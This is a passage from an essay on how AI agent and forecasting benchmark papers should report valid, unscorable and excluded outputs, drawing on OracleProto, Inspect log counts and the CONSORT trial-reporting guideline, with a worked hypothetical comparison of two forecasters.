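Current papers fall well short of this. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), a pilot audit, scored papers from 0 to 1 on how much they disclosed about their evaluations. Agent benchmark papers averaged 0.38, compared with 0.66 for papers on older kinds of benchmark. None of the agent benchmark papers fully specified its evaluation software, mainly because they linked to packages whose contents can change. The audit is small and, by its own account, may not have scored the right things.

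The counts can fit in a short table, like the one in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026), which gives the number of valid answers for nine models under three conditions. GPT-5.6-terra has all 250 answers in each condition, while Gemini-3.6-Flash has between 221 and 226. Logs can also contain extra rows, and the table lists 666 duplicate records that the researchers removed for GPT-4o-mini.

Researchers can also publish results under more than one parser. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) reports its main results using a parser that tolerates small formatting differences, and uses a strict parser and the originally stored answers to check how much the choice of parser matters. Hasan and Lwowski recommend reporting at least two scoring rules and the share of outputs that the parser couldn't read.

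### How OracleProto and Inspect keep count

Ma and colleagues first published OracleProto in May 2026. Its parser returns either a set of chosen answers or the symbol ⊥, which marks an output that the software can't evaluate, such as a refusal or an answer outside the list of options. They keep validity separate from correctness by defining two indicators for each output:

$$v = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the parser's result is not } \bot\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad r = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the answer matches the truth}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

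The second indicator, r, is defined only when v = 1. The average of v is the evaluability rate. If an agent gives 90 valid outputs on 100 questions, and 54 of those are right, its evaluability rate is 90%, its accuracy on valid outputs is 60%, and its accuracy with invalid outputs counted as wrong is 54%. A reader who has any two of these figures can calculate the third.

OracleProto's framework allows researchers to report the evaluability rate, but none of the paper's tables includes it. Ma and colleagues score invalid outputs as zero, but they give no official score to a model configuration with any missing attempts or unresolved infrastructure failures. All 27 configurations in their paper have the full 900 outcomes.

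Even here, n depends on the metric. On questions with several right answers, the main score counts invalid attempts as zero, while the rates for missed and wrongly selected options cover only valid attempts.

The Inspect evaluation software counts samples at several stages. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, a reference page for the log format, the total is the number of samples in the dataset multiplied by the number of attempts at each, and the completed count is the number that finished without an error. Each scorer also has its own counts of scored and unscored samples. In UK AISI's scoring example, one of the four samples crashed and another got an unreadable verdict, so the total is 4 and the completed count should be 3. The accuracy is 1/2, based on two scored samples, with one unscored.

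UK AISI explains that if an evaluation continues after a sample error, the user sees a warning. The log keeps the error message and any earlier errors that led to a retry.

Inspect also has standard reason codes. Three describe failures by the tested model: a reply in the wrong format, a refusal and an empty reply. The other two cover a grader that gives no usable verdict and other scoring failures. None covers an error above a threshold, but the field accepts any text, so researchers could add a code for it. If somebody invalidates a sample after the run, the log can record who did it, when and why. The log also stores the version of the evaluation code and whether the code had unsaved changes when the evaluation ran.

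The summary counts can still mislead when an agent attempts each sample several times, because Inspect combines the attempts before it counts. By default, one correct attempt and one unscored attempt become a single scored sample with full marks, which adds nothing to the unscored count. The individual attempts remain in the log, so a reader needs the log to find the unscored attempt.

### The flow diagram in clinical trials

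Medical trials have a similar problem. If a drug makes the sickest patients drop out, averaging over the remaining patients makes the drug look better than it is. Many medical journals endorse CONSORT, a reporting guideline dating from 1996, under which trial reports should include a diagram showing what happened to everyone who entered the trial.

*CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the latest version of the reporting guideline for randomised trials. For each group, a trial report should give the number of people randomly assigned, the number who received the intended treatment, the number in the main analysis, and the losses and exclusions after assignment, with reasons. It should also state how the researchers handled missing data and which analyses they planned in advance. In a forecasting benchmark, the number assigned corresponds to N and the number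 analysed to n.

Some evidence suggests that the CONSORT guideline helps. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review covering 16,604 trials in which journals that endorsed CONSORT had more complete reporting on 25 of 27 items. They caution that this doesn't prove endorsement caused the difference, since better journals may be more likely to endorse CONSORT. Reporting can also be slow to improve. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites samples in which the share of trials reporting an adequate method of random assignment rose from 21% in 2000 to 34% in 2006. Two later studies found about 40%, and another found 32%.

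Anyone with saved forecasts can rescore them in minutes, so a benchmark paper can include, in addition to the diagram, the score under several rules for handling unscorable and extreme-error rows. Researchers running a trial don't have this option, because they can't go back and treat a patient who left.

### A reporting table and how to use it

Such a table could look like this for Heron and Kestrel. All 1,000 true temperatures are valid, and the fallback forecast is yesterday's temperature, which misses by 5 °C on average.

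| | Heron | Kestrel |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled (N) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Recorded | 998 | 1,000 |
| Crashed | 8 | 3 |
| Finished but unreadable | 30 | 7 |
| Readable | 960 | 990 |
| Error no larger than 20 °C (n for the published score) | 935 | 990 |
| **Mean error, 20 °C threshold (published)** | **2.20 °C** | **2.39 °C** |
| Mean error, 10 °C threshold | 2.20 °C (935 rows) | 2.00 °C (960 rows) |
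| Mean error, 40 °C threshold | 2.78 °C (955 rows) | 2.39 °C (990 rows) |
| Mean error, no threshold, unusable rows deleted | 3.04 °C | 2.39 °C |
| Mean error, no threshold, fallback for unusable rows | 3.12 °C | 2.42 °C |

Suppose the paper's headline result is that Heron beats Kestrel by 0.19 °C. The published counts show that Heron's score leaves out 65 samples and Kestrel's leaves out 10, so the two scores cover different sets of samples. The threshold excludes 25 of Heron's samples and none of Kestrel's. From the counts and the threshold alone, a reader can calculate that Heron's mean over its readable rows is at least 2.66 °C, which is worse than Kestrel's.

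Kestrel is also ahead at 10 °C, at 40 °C and with no threshold. The 40 °C row leaves out Heron's five worst misses and Heron still scores 2.78 °C, so it is behind even if those misses were only answers given in Fahrenheit.

Including the unusable rows would probably not put Heron ahead either. If all 40 of its missing forecasts had been perfect, its mean over 1,000 samples would be 2.92 °C. Kestrel would still be ahead unless its ten missing forecasts were off by more than about 55 °C on average. The reader can reject the headline without seeing any forecasts, but would need the row-level errors to calculate a paired confidence interval for Kestrel's lead.

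### What publication costs

Licences are an obstacle because a benchmark may use market data or news that its creators can't redistribute. Even a table of forecasts and errors can reveal the data. If a forecast of \$102 was \$2 too high, the price was \$100. Researchers could instead publish only the size of each error, labelling each sample with a random number that is the same for every system. Outsiders could then test any error threshold and compare systems on shared samples, although they couldn't check that the errors were correct.

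*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing results on individual questions by default, "whenever legally and ethically feasible". That exception is reasonable, but it shouldn't cover the counts and the code. *AgentAtlas* (2026) plans to release a representative subset or redacted examples if a full release isn't possible. An outsider could use these to see how the evaluation works but not to verify an average, especially when the rows in question are a few extreme ones.

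Published answers can also end up in the training data of later models. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes this risk for human forecasts, which a model could copy from public websites. The risk is serious for a fixed set of secret questions. It matters less in forecasting, because the outcomes usually become public anyway and a live benchmark can release the rows after its questions resolve. OracleProto's rule on knowledge cutoffs would also exclude any model trained after researchers published the rows, though the search tool would still have to block those rows. If a benchmark must keep its questions secret, an independent auditor could check the full log privately.

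Publishing the parser and the error threshold might help developers game the score, but keeping the threshold secret wouldn't stop a disastrous forecast from improving the average by being excluded.

The weakest objection to publishing these details is that they make papers longer, since the table for Heron and Kestrel has 11 rows and the individual results can go in an online file. Even when a licence or the need for secrecy restricts the data, researchers can almost always publish the threshold values, the scoring code without its data, N and n, the number of exclusions for each reason, and the scores under alternative rules. TimeClaw could list its thresholds and counts in one appendix table without revealing any share prices, news stories or test answers.
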